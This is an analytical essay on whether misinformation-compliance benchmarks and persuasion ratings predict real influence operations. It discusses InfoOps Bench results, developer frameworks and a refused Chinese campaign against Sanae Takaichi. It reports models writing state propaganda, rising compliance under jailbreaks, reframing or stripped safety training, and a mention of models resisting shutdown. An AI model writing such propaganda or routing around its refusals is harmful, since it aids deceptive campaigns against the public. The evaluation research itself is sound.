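# What laboratory misinformation-generation scores predict about real influence operations

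## Influence operations and the scores meant to anticipate them

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion or political decisions while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Governments, political parties, companies and marketing firms for hire all run them. Operators, the people who do the work, have long relied on fake social media accounts, imitation news sites and paid commentators. Language models can now write fluent text on almost any subject, so their developers and outside researchers test whether the models will write propaganda, how well it reads and how persuasive it sounds. People treat the resulting scores as warnings about what operators could do to the public, but it is hard to say how well the scores predict this.

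Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the person sharing it believes. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. An influence operation can use either, but does not have to. A network of fake accounts that posts only true stories about one candidate's failings is still an influence operation, because it deceives people about who is posting. So a model that refuses to write falsehoods may still write everything such a network needs.

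Most public knowledge of these operations comes from two sources, both of which cover only what someone has detected. Companies publish takedown reports describing operations whose accounts they have removed, and monitoring groups (observatories, institutes and public bodies) track operations from outside the platforms.

In a hypothetical influence operation, a government wants a neighbouring country to drop a gas pipeline that would bypass its own territory. It pays a marketing firm, where three people plan a campaign about the danger of leaks. They set up a local-looking news site, the *Coast Courier*, and sixty social media accounts with the names and faces of people who don't exist. A language model writes the articles and comments, some accurate and some made up. The accounts share links to the articles, mostly with one another. Then a real resident shares one of the stories, about dead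 fish, with a fishing group of 9,000 members. A few hundred people read it, some come to like the pipeline less, and a handful sign a petition.

### From output to effect

Seven steps lie between the model's output and that petition, and the campaign can fail at any of them.

1. Agreement to write: the model produces the articles or refuses.
2. Text quality: the articles are fluent, suit the audience and could pass for a local reporter's work.
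3. Production: the firm turns out enough material, on time and within budget, along with account profiles, pictures and translations.
4. Placement: the material goes up somewhere, under accounts that the platform leaves standing.
5. Exposure: real people see it. One exposure is one occasion on which a person sees a piece of content, and an operation's reach is the number of people its content gets in front of.
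6. Opinion change: some of those people think differently afterwards, for some length of time.
7. Behaviour: someone votes, donates, signs or decides differently.

A step in an influence operation can succeed even if an earlier one fails or is skipped. If a model refuses to write the articles, the firm running the operation can write them itself or try another model. A post with a false polling date can keep a voter at home without changing their opinions.

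The arithmetic behind the chain is simple. Suppose an operation produces N exposures, and write e₁ for the change in opinion that exposure 1 causes, e₂ for exposure 2, and so on. The effect of the whole operation is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N = N × ē

where ē is the average effect per exposure. This holds by definition, provided each e stands for what that exposure adds to everything the person has already seen. A tenth sight of the dead fish may add nothing. An e can also be negative, for instance when a reader spots the fake and turns against its message. Opinions drift back, too, so anyone who uses the sum has to pick a date at which to count.

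Uplift is what an operator achieves with a given AI model minus what the same operator would achieve with the best alternative:

U = E_model − E_alt

The alternative is rarely silence. The marketing firm could hire freelancers, copy articles from elsewhere, or use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Writing out N and ē for both cases splits the uplift into a gain from better text and a gain from more exposures:

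U = N_alt × (ē_model − ē_alt) + (N_model − N_alt) × ē_model

Suppose, for illustration, that articles by freelancers would have brought the *Courier* 50,000 exposures, each moving opinion by an average of 0.02 points on a 100-point scale, for a total of 1,000 points. A model whose articles move readers by 0.03 points would produce 1,500 points from the same exposures, an uplift of 500. With only 2,000 exposures, the uplift would be only 20. If the model also lets the firm publish ten times as many articles, and this doubles the exposures to 100,000, the uplift rises to 2,000, three quarters of which comes from the added exposures. A laboratory comparison of two texts can measure, at best, the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 points per exposure.

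Cheaper production affects the result only through how the operator uses the savings. Spending them on advertising raises N, but if the operator keeps them as profit, the public sees no difference.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning in the field, which makes results hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the conflicting usages. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute looks at how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve an operator. The paper also points out that "uplift" implies improvement. But uplift calculated by subtraction could be negative, for example if model-written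 posts got the marketing firm's accounts caught sooner.

### What the usual tests observe

Evaluations of misuse mostly define success in one of three ways. The simplest is compliance. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, as in the benchmark InfoOps Bench, and report the compliance rate, the share of requests for which it produces the requested content. This measures only whether the model agrees to write. Other testers measure text quality, meaning whether the text is fluent, believable and free of slips that would give it away.

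Success can also mean that raters find the text persuasive. The raters may be people or a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judged persuasiveness is another observation of text quality. It includes the rater's prediction of how readers will respond, but nobody checks whether the text changed anyone's opinion. To observe opinion change, researchers need measured persuasion, which is the difference in opinion between people who saw a message and a comparison group who did not.

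None of these definitions covers production, placement or exposure. Evidence on exposure comes from takedown reports and monitoring groups, some of which grade operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale of how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. Measuring uplift would require a trial that gives the model to some operators but not others.

There is still a reasonable case for testing the early steps. If a model can't write a passable article, nothing later in the chain can come from its articles, so a low score might at least rule out harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argues more generally that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that a high result on them does not establish it. For propaganda, though, a low score rules out harm only when the operator can't get the articles elsewhere. One model's refusal does little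 to prevent harm if a free model of similar quality will write the same article. Low scores are therefore most informative when every model available to the operator gets them, which a test of a single model can't show.

Academic research has clustered towards the same end of the chain. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third raised the concern that it would undermine democratic decision-making. A little more than a fifth raised the concern that it would make influence operations easier to scale, and similar shares raised concerns about persuasion and declining trust in institutions. Nine of the 86 claimed to measure impact, using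 surveys or experiments to test whether people could tell AI content from human content, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether exposure to AI content affected their memory. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics and media. Going by that description, they measured recognition, confidence and memory, but not political opinion or behaviour.

The count stops in 2024, and thirty of the 86 publications came out that year, so it describes a young literature. The reasons Lai and colleagues give for the gap are less dated. They argue that experiments assume a single piece of content can be isolated as the main cause of a belief, whereas in life people have prior notions and see many messages, often repeatedly. This criticism seems slightly unfair. Random assignment lets researchers measure what one message adds, however small, even if it is not the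 main cause of a belief. Researchers do need to defend the assumption that the message would add as much in a crowded feed, among people who never agreed to read it.

Their point about baselines is stronger. To know how much generative AI enhances influence operations, researchers would need to know what operations produced before it, and most existing work consists of case studies that nobody has standardized for comparison. This missing baseline is E_alt in the sum above. Fraud is easier to study because victims were already reporting their financial losses before generative AI arrived. Lai and colleagues also describe the relation between an operation's output and its reach as complex and nonlinear, so counting AI-written articles won't make up for the missing baseline.

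### Who acts on the scores

The scores matter because companies use them when deciding how to release a model. Developers usually publish a system card, a long document of test results, with a new model. The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which set out in advance what abilities would require extra safeguards. Persuasion has never fit well into these frameworks.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion risks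 do not fit these criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each of the five criteria. Its wording suggests that persuasion failed on severity, and a swung referendum does not obviously meet a threshold of deaths and dollars. The "net new" criterion is more revealing because it is close to uplift. An outcome is net new only if the tools of, say, 2021 could not produce it at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. Influence operations were common well before 2021, so a case for tracking persuasion would have to rest on scale, cost or the kind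 of operator, and ratings of text do not measure any of these.

Critics noticed the change immediately. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy, as saying that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI returned to persuasion in its later Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code covers the models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of ability each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no score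 on a propaganda test can move an OpenAI model into a higher tier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because placement and exposure happen only after release, but a developer that monitors its own service can't see what operators do with open-weight models on their own machines.

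By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Google representative told Axios that the company had a new suite of evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) described one of its studies, which randomly assigned people to AI conditions or to a baseline without AI.

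Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists the level as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. That wording fits a person talking to a chatbot better than it fits the readers of the *Coast Courier*, who never interact with the model. Google counts harm as additional relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it also considers what other public models offer. The two comparisons can give very different results, because generative AI as a whole might help operators a great deal while one more model, released alongside many similar ones, adds almost nothing.

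Anthropic's main voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Manipulation comes under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with the Californian law and the EU code. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, its list of risks did not mention harmful manipulation, but by July 2026 the list on Anthropic's transparency hub did.

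Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model can carry out an influence campaign autonomously. Anthropic ran the test on a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards, so the result reflects ability rather than willingness. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

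## Compliance: whether a model agrees to write the content

Unlike Anthropic's campaign test, a compliance test measures willingness, so researchers run it on the publicly available versions of models. The resulting count is easy to produce and compare across models, which probably explains its popularity.

### Earlier refusal tests

The first counts used small sets of prompts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. In one, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. It met 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 requests for disinformation. In the other, testers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write up 100 false narratives. ChatGPT wrote up 98 and Bard 80.

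General safety benchmarks treated misinformation as one harm among many. *HarmBench* (2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours, including a category for misinformation and disinformation, and measures how often various attacks get a model to carry them out. On OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama 2, the attacks succeeded more often in that category than in any other. Researchers still use HarmBench, partly because models do not yet score near the maximum. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a collection of safety tests called HELM Safety, found a pass rate of 67% on HarmBench, compared with 92% to 94% on the saturated refusal datasets. But only 65 of the 398 HarmBench items in the audit concern misinformation, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of whether it will write propaganda.

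Williams and colleagues built DisElect, a dataset that more closely follows the work of an election operation. It contains 2,200 prompts for news articles, account profiles, posts and replies. Some of the requested content misleads residents of British towns about when or how to vote, and some makes fictitious claims about members of parliament. A judge model sorted the answers of 13 models into four groups: compliance, refusal, "soft" refusal that dodges the request, and incoherent text. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than a tenth of the prompts on either topic, although Williams and colleagues did not try to get round refusals. Those three models refused far more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless election questions.

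The oldest models in DisElect hardly ever refused outright, but their compliance rates were low because they often couldn't do the task. The five earliest produced 83.5% of all the incoherent and soft-refusing answers. A compliance rate therefore reflects both willingness and competence unless the labels separate them.

Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, objected that a refusal rate measures only the likelihood of getting disinformation and ignores how harmful the text is. Schlicht gave three chatbots 50 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and had each chatbot respond to every claim in four different roles, producing 600 answers. A false answer earned one point for the claim and further points for lacking a disclaimer, naming a well-known person unprompted, and naming a known organisation unprompted. Schlicht combined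 these points with the likelihood of disinformation to calculate each chatbot's expected harm, which was highest for GPT-4o. Yet when asked whether the claims were correct, GPT-4o failed on only one of the 50, and the other two chatbots failed on none. So a model can recognize a falsehood and still write an article supporting it. *HarmProfile* (2026) cites later work that found a persistent mismatch between how often attacks on a model succeed and how capable of harm its answers are.

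### How InfoOps Bench works

DisElect and HarmBench are fixed lists of requests, which developers can train against and which go out of date. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) draws its requests from current propaganda. It covers campaigns by one state to influence the public of another, which includes state media that operate openly but excludes domestic parties and firms with private clients.

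Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The sources include state broadcasters, covert sites traced to a government, and the accounts of officials and diplomats. Software extracts claims, meaning self-contained allegations that would do harm if widely believed and shared, and discards any it has already extracted.

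A language model then gives each new claim a harm score from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to assume that the claim is false and estimate the harm if a large share of citizens believed it. A claim that the government is about to introduce nationwide martial law would score 10. Because the model assumes that the campaign has already succeeded, the score doesn't measure how likely people are to believe the claim.

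Another model fact-checks the claims, using a web search restricted to mainstream outlets and fact-checking sites. Quelle and colleagues keep only high-harm claims and exclude from the scores any found to be true. They also argue that a model that repackages an accurate claim for a state campaign is still taking part in the campaign. That seems right, but the scores don't cover such cases, so they would leave out the accurate half of the *Coast Courier*'s output.

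Each week the system samples 50 claims and presents each one to every model in four framings. The simplest is a plain request for a social media post. The more elaborate ones give the model a role in which promoting the claim would be ordinary work. None mentions disinformation, the claim's origin or whether it is true. The model has to recognize the problem from the claim alone, without a web search, so the benchmark tests whether it can do that as well as whether it is willing to write the content.

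A judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, reads each answer and determines whether it contains a usable post, whether the claim is still in it, what has happened to the claim, and whether the answer openly disputes it. The answer then gets one of four labels:

- Amplified: the post makes the claim more harmful, for example with invented sources or consequences.
- Preserved: the post restates the claim as given.
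- Attenuated: the claim is there, but most or all of what made it harmful has gone.
- Refused: the answer doesn't pass on the claim.

The compliance rate is the share of judged answers labelled "amplified" or "preserved". The paper's headline figure, "integrity", is 100% minus that rate. Quelle and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labellers on compliance in 92.3% of cases and on the exact severity in 84.6%.

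### What the 17 models did

Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. Model size did not explain the spread. The smallest Mistral model tested, with 3 billion parameters, complied almost as often as the largest, and both complied far more often than much bigger models from other developers. The table gives results for nine of the 17 models and for two control experiments.

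| Model | Developer | State-linked claims: compliance (%) | Of which amplified (points) | Benign claims: compliance (%) | China-critical claims: compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.0 | 1.1 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 13.2 | 0.5 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 25.3 | 0.7 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 44.5 | 0.0 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 63.8 | 1.5 | 98 | 90 |
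| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 66.6 | 4.2 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 75.6 | 6.1 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 78.3 | 9.5 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 90.7 | 62.2 | 96 | 98 |

The labels show differences between models that the compliance rate does not. The three Ministral models amplified more than 60% of the time. In an example from an earlier run, Ministral 8B added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim. DeepSeek V3 repeated the claim unchanged, and Claude Haiku called it a conspiracy theory and refused.

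GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it never amplified a claim and it attenuated 35.4% of them. About a fifth of its answers fell in the "refused" group. Since every answer contained a post, these were presumably posts that dropped the claim or argued against it. An operator who automated requests to Sol would find more than half of the posts useless for the purpose and would need someone to sort them.

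Across models, compliance was highest for the plain request and lowest for a framing that asked for a rewrite. Operators seem to lose nothing by asking openly, at least with these four framings.

Small differences at the top of the table deserve little weight. If the judge erred on 7.7% of answers regardless of the model, a model that never complied would still score about 8%. Such errors could easily account for part of the gap between Haiku's 9.0% and Opus 5's 13.2%, but the gap between Haiku and Ministral is too large for them to explain.

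The compliance rate is also a share of answers, whereas an operator cares about the share of claims that get through. Each claim appears in four framings, and an operator who tries all four needs only one to work. Haiku complied in 9% of answers, which could cover 9% of the claims, if the same ones got through in all four framings, or as many as 36%, if each got through in only one. More attempts or a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, could raise that share further. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages, where safety training tends to be weaker.

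The results cover only the models in the line-up of 26 July 2026. The companion website adds new claims every week, and Quelle and colleagues replace models when developers release successors. Earlier models in a family are a poor guide to a new model's compliance rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time, and its successor, Opus 5, complied more than four times as often.

Weekly renewal stops models from memorizing the benchmark's claims. Quelle and colleagues argue that it also stops models from saturating the benchmark, but a model that refused every request would still score full marks every week.

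The paper says its numbers measure "a model's propensity for use within a state campaign, rather than its efficacy" in changing beliefs, spreading disinformation or having any other real-world effect. But its abstract finds potential for influence operations to be "substantially aided" by leading models. The benchmark can't support the word "substantially" because it doesn't measure what operators could do without the models.

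### What the controls change

A model might refuse because it recognizes a harmful claim, or because it avoids political posts altogether. To tell these reasons apart, Quelle and colleagues also asked models for posts promoting 50 dull, accurate political claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. They call the difference in compliance between these claims and the state-linked ones "discrimination".

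Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of the benign requests, so part of its low score on propaganda comes from general caution. The 30% shortfall slightly overstates that caution, because Haiku often wrote the post but added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, which the judge labelled as attenuation. Ministral 14B complied with 96% of the benign requests and 91% of the propaganda requests, so it barely distinguished between them.

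Models rank differently on discrimination than on compliance. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 Mini, which Quelle and colleagues had dropped from the weekly test but kept in the controls, scored 63 points for discrimination, slightly ahead of Haiku's 61. Yet Mini complied with 34% of the propaganda requests and Haiku with 9%. A developer who wants a useful and reasonably safe product might prefer Mini, even though an operator would get almost four times as many usable answers from it as from Haiku.

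A model may refuse to write an article because it detects misinformation or because it is cautious in general. The reason hardly matters for predicting what an operator can get today, since the operator doesn't get the article either way. It matters more for predicting what an operator can get next year. Customers complain about needless refusals, and a developer who responds to them may remove the general caution without noticing that it caused most of the refusals to write misinformation.

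The other control used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign claims but only 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% to 24%, partly because Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests. Compliance fell by only 7 percentage points for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese. Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims than with the benign ones.

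Kimi agreed to promote state propaganda 25.3% of the time, the lowest rate outside Anthropic's models. It agreed to promote true statements about Chinese repression about as rarely. Without this control, its low rate on propaganda would look like the result of good safety training.

Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship explains part of the resistance that DeepSeek and Moonshot models show in the main test. I would say this less firmly because the propaganda comes from Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets, which seldom criticize Beijing. A filter against criticism of China should let most of it through.

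A filter that reacts to any mention of a sensitive subject might also block it, but showing that would require counting how many of the refused claims touched on such subjects. Either way, such a filter would not hinder an operator working for Beijing.

### The most compliant model that will do

Because the marketing firm behind the *Coast Courier* can switch models after a refusal, it can settle on whichever one complies most and writes well enough. Write A for the set of models that an operator can get hold of and that are good enough for the job, and c for a model's compliance rate. The rate that the operator faces is then roughly

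c* = the highest c among the models in A

The average compliance rate across the 17 models in InfoOps Bench is 56%. If Anthropic made its three models refuse everything, the average would fall to 54%. That change would not affect an operator who uses Ministral, but it would matter a great deal to one who could use only Claude.

The argument depends on what counts as good enough. Ministral 14B has the highest compliance rate, but it tends to invent details, which may be a nuisance to an operator with a fixed message. GLM 5.2 most often repeated claims exactly as given, in 69.5% of its answers. Ratings of text quality also matter, because a model that complies but writes badly doesn't belong in A.

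Some evidence suggests that A is large for short political texts. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) got small models on ordinary hardware to write coherent political messages in assigned personas. Persona design explained more of the models' behaviour than the choice of model did. Olejnik concluded that defenders should worry less about restricting access to models and more about detecting campaigns. A year later, Olejnik ran the main experiments of a simulated operation on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that complied 78.3% of the time in InfoOps Bench.

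Open-weight models also let an operator remove the safety training. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tested eight models with a range of attacks. Success rates for misinformation ran from 5.75% to 80%, and the highest was for an open-weight model without its safety training. But two unmodified models also exceeded 70%, so removing the safety training added little for misinformation. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia expect operators to use different models for different jobs. Enkrypt AI, which contributed to the report, sells AI security products, so the figures are best read as a rough indication.

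### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In one case, an operator carried on after a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the draft plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

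At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead largely as drafted, but without the part about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags listed in the report and found memes and comments on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, posted by accounts mostly created in late October. One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated. None of the content appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

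Hardly anyone saw the campaign. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, its posts on X and Pixiv typically got no engagement, and its most popular meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The refusal did not stop the campaign, and the user had plenty of alternatives. Other status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm either. The refusal's effect is harder to judge. Account removals and a lack of followers are more obvious causes of the campaign's low reach than the loss of ChatGPT, and a better plan would have fixed neither. The original hashtag does suggest weaker tools, because it was in slightly unnatural Japanese and the accounts began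 using a more idiomatic version in November. ChatGPT might have suggested that version in the first place, but the operators might never have asked it to.

This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in publicizing its models' refusals. The Chinese government rejects it. Savov's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*, quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as seeing no basis for the accusation. But the posts were public and matched a status report written before anyone outside the operation had connected them.

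The case also differs from InfoOps Bench, whose prompts request single posts without revealing their purpose. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign whose purpose was clear from the request, but it was willing to edit the reports. A developer's compliance rate on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how its model behaves on another.

### What refusals still achieve

A refusal can remove at most the uplift, U, because the operator can switch to another model. If that model is slower, more expensive or worse at the task, the refusal hinders the operator even when the campaign goes ahead.

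Operators don't treat all models as interchangeable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, whose users relied on VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer there. They could have used Chinese models instead, and OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't. Better English and habit are possible reasons. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from two more operations, one of which had used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. These cases are evidence against perfect substitution between models, but OpenAI sees only the operators who use its services, so its reports omit those who chose an open-weight model from the start.

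The Chinese accounts also show that a refusal can shift an operation's work without ending it. ChatGPT would not write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. The same group of accounts still used it to write comments about data centres and electricity prices, help automate their work, and edit internal reports. Many of the comments accompanied links to genuine news stories, so a filter for false claims would have caught little.

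Delay matters most when a campaign has a deadline. In the Takaichi case, at most about two weeks passed between the refusal and the status report, and nobody outside the operation knows how long the refusal delayed it. A two-week delay would be serious in the last month before an election but trivial in a campaign that runs for years.

Attempts to use a hosted model also leave records with its developer. OpenAI found the anti-Takaichi posts because the user had pasted their hashtags into ChatGPT, and it then connected one of the accounts to earlier harassment of Li Ying. An operator who runs a model on a private machine leaves no such record. But OpenAI saw the hashtags only because the user kept using ChatGPT after the refusal and made a request that it accepted. This is an argument for monitoring hosted models, which is harder if strict refusals drive operators away.

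Refusals probably most hinder people with few options, such as a lone activist who knows one chatbot and lacks the skill or patience to run another. That chatbot may be the only model available to them, in which case only its compliance rate matters. A state agency with hundreds of staff will find a model that agrees to write, so the effect of a refusal depends on how much worse that model's text is than the refusing model's would have been.

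## Ratings of fluency, credibility and persuasiveness

Researchers compare how well models write by rating their text. They ask people whether the text is credible or whether a human wrote it, have a judge model score its persuasiveness, or count its rhetorical techniques. These methods are quick and fairly cheap, but they can forecast influence only if the higher-rated text also changes more minds. Even before anyone applied such ratings to language models, communication researchers doubted that ratings could show this.

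### Human readers

Testers show people a text without naming its author and ask how credible it is, or whether a person or a machine wrote it. They report the average rating or the share of correct guesses. If half the texts come from people, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so a share near 50% means that people can't reliably tell the machine's texts from human ones.

*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on six propaganda tasks. Opposition to sanctions on China doubled among survey participants who read five GPT-3 messages. The researchers had picked those messages from the model's output, so the result reflects human selection as well as GPT-3's writing.

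In their 2022 paper, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested news stories written by the older GPT-2. Readers rated the credibility of stories from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, and those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version at 6.91. The paper reports that readers were largely unable to tell the machine's stories from human ones, and that the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy.

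In 2023, Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people tweets written by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. Participants did no better than chance at guessing which tweets GPT-3 had written. They recognized 92% of the false human tweets as false and 89% of the false GPT-3 tweets, a difference that would give an operator only a small advantage. In 2024, Vykopal and colleagues had ten models write news articles on 20 false narratives. Annotators recorded whether each article read like news, supported the narrative and offered arguments for it. GPT-4, used as a judge, answered the same questions.

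Human ratings can rise for reasons that have little to do with the model. Researchers may show only its best outputs, or compare them with poorly written human text. Kreps and colleagues found that party loyalty also affects how credible readers find a story, so the choice of readers can change the average rating.

Asking readers whether a person or an AI wrote a text also can't show that a newer model writes better once readers are only guessing. Readers were already at chance with GPT-3, and Olejnik reports that people in the study by Williams and colleagues told AI content from human content only 42% of the time.

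### Judge models and counts of techniques

A judge model receives a text or conversation, a scoring guide and sometimes a description of the intended reader, and returns a number. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek V3.2 both as the judge and to play the person whom the tested model tries to persuade. This person has a profile of traits and speaking style that is not given to the tested model. After three rounds of conversation, the judge gives scores out of 9 for quality, how well the arguments suit the person, and their effect on them.

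Judge models don't always favour their own writing. In Olejnik's study, Qwen3-30B was both the judge and one of the four models tested, and it gave its own replies the lowest marks for staying in character.

An evaluator could make the same texts look very persuasive or hardly persuasive by changing the instructions to the model that rates them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Half the replies in the test had changed the poster's mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of the replies successful when it played the original poster, and about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

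Researchers can count propaganda techniques instead of rating persuasiveness overall. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles and ran the articles through two kinds of detector. One classified whole articles, and labelled 99% of those by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, compared with 77% of those by Llama 3.1. The other searched each sentence for techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear as human propagandists, and three times as much flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride).

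False alarms inflate such counts. The detector for flag-waving marked a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake, and the one for loaded language marked a description of sugar prices as "languishing". A longer article also gives the detectors more sentences to flag. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, counted words associated with moral values in 134,136 AI-written attacks on the press releases of US government agencies. GPT-4's attacks often used words about care and protection, and Llama 3.1's often used words about loyalty. Neither set of counts measures readers' reactions, so an article with four times as many appeals to fear might tire readers rather than frighten them.

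### Separating one model from another

Ψ-Bench covers ten models. In its debates on controversial opinions, nine scored between 7.65 and 8.25 for quality, and the small Qwen3-8B scored lower. The quality score can therefore identify a weak model but does little to distinguish the stronger ones. Scores for effect varied more, from 3.51 to 6.12. The table shows five of the models and adds a column for conversations in which the model asks for an everyday favour, such as a lift to the airport.

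| Model | Debate: quality | Debate: effect | Everyday request: effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.94 | 3.51 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B | 7.66 | 4.20 | 5.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.25 | 5.71 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.22 | 5.89 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.12 | 6.12 | 5.88 |

These results make it hard to rank models by general persuasive ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in the debates but eighth at asking for favours, where it did worse than Qwen3-8B, the weakest debater. Persuasive ability may differ that much between tasks, or the simulated people may react oddly. Either way, forecasting influence operations requires a task that resembles them, and debating someone who replies is not much like publishing an article in the *Coast Courier*.

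Olejnik's scores varied even less between models. When the four small models replied directly to forum posts, their scores for staying in character ranged only from 4.07 to 4.39 out of 5.

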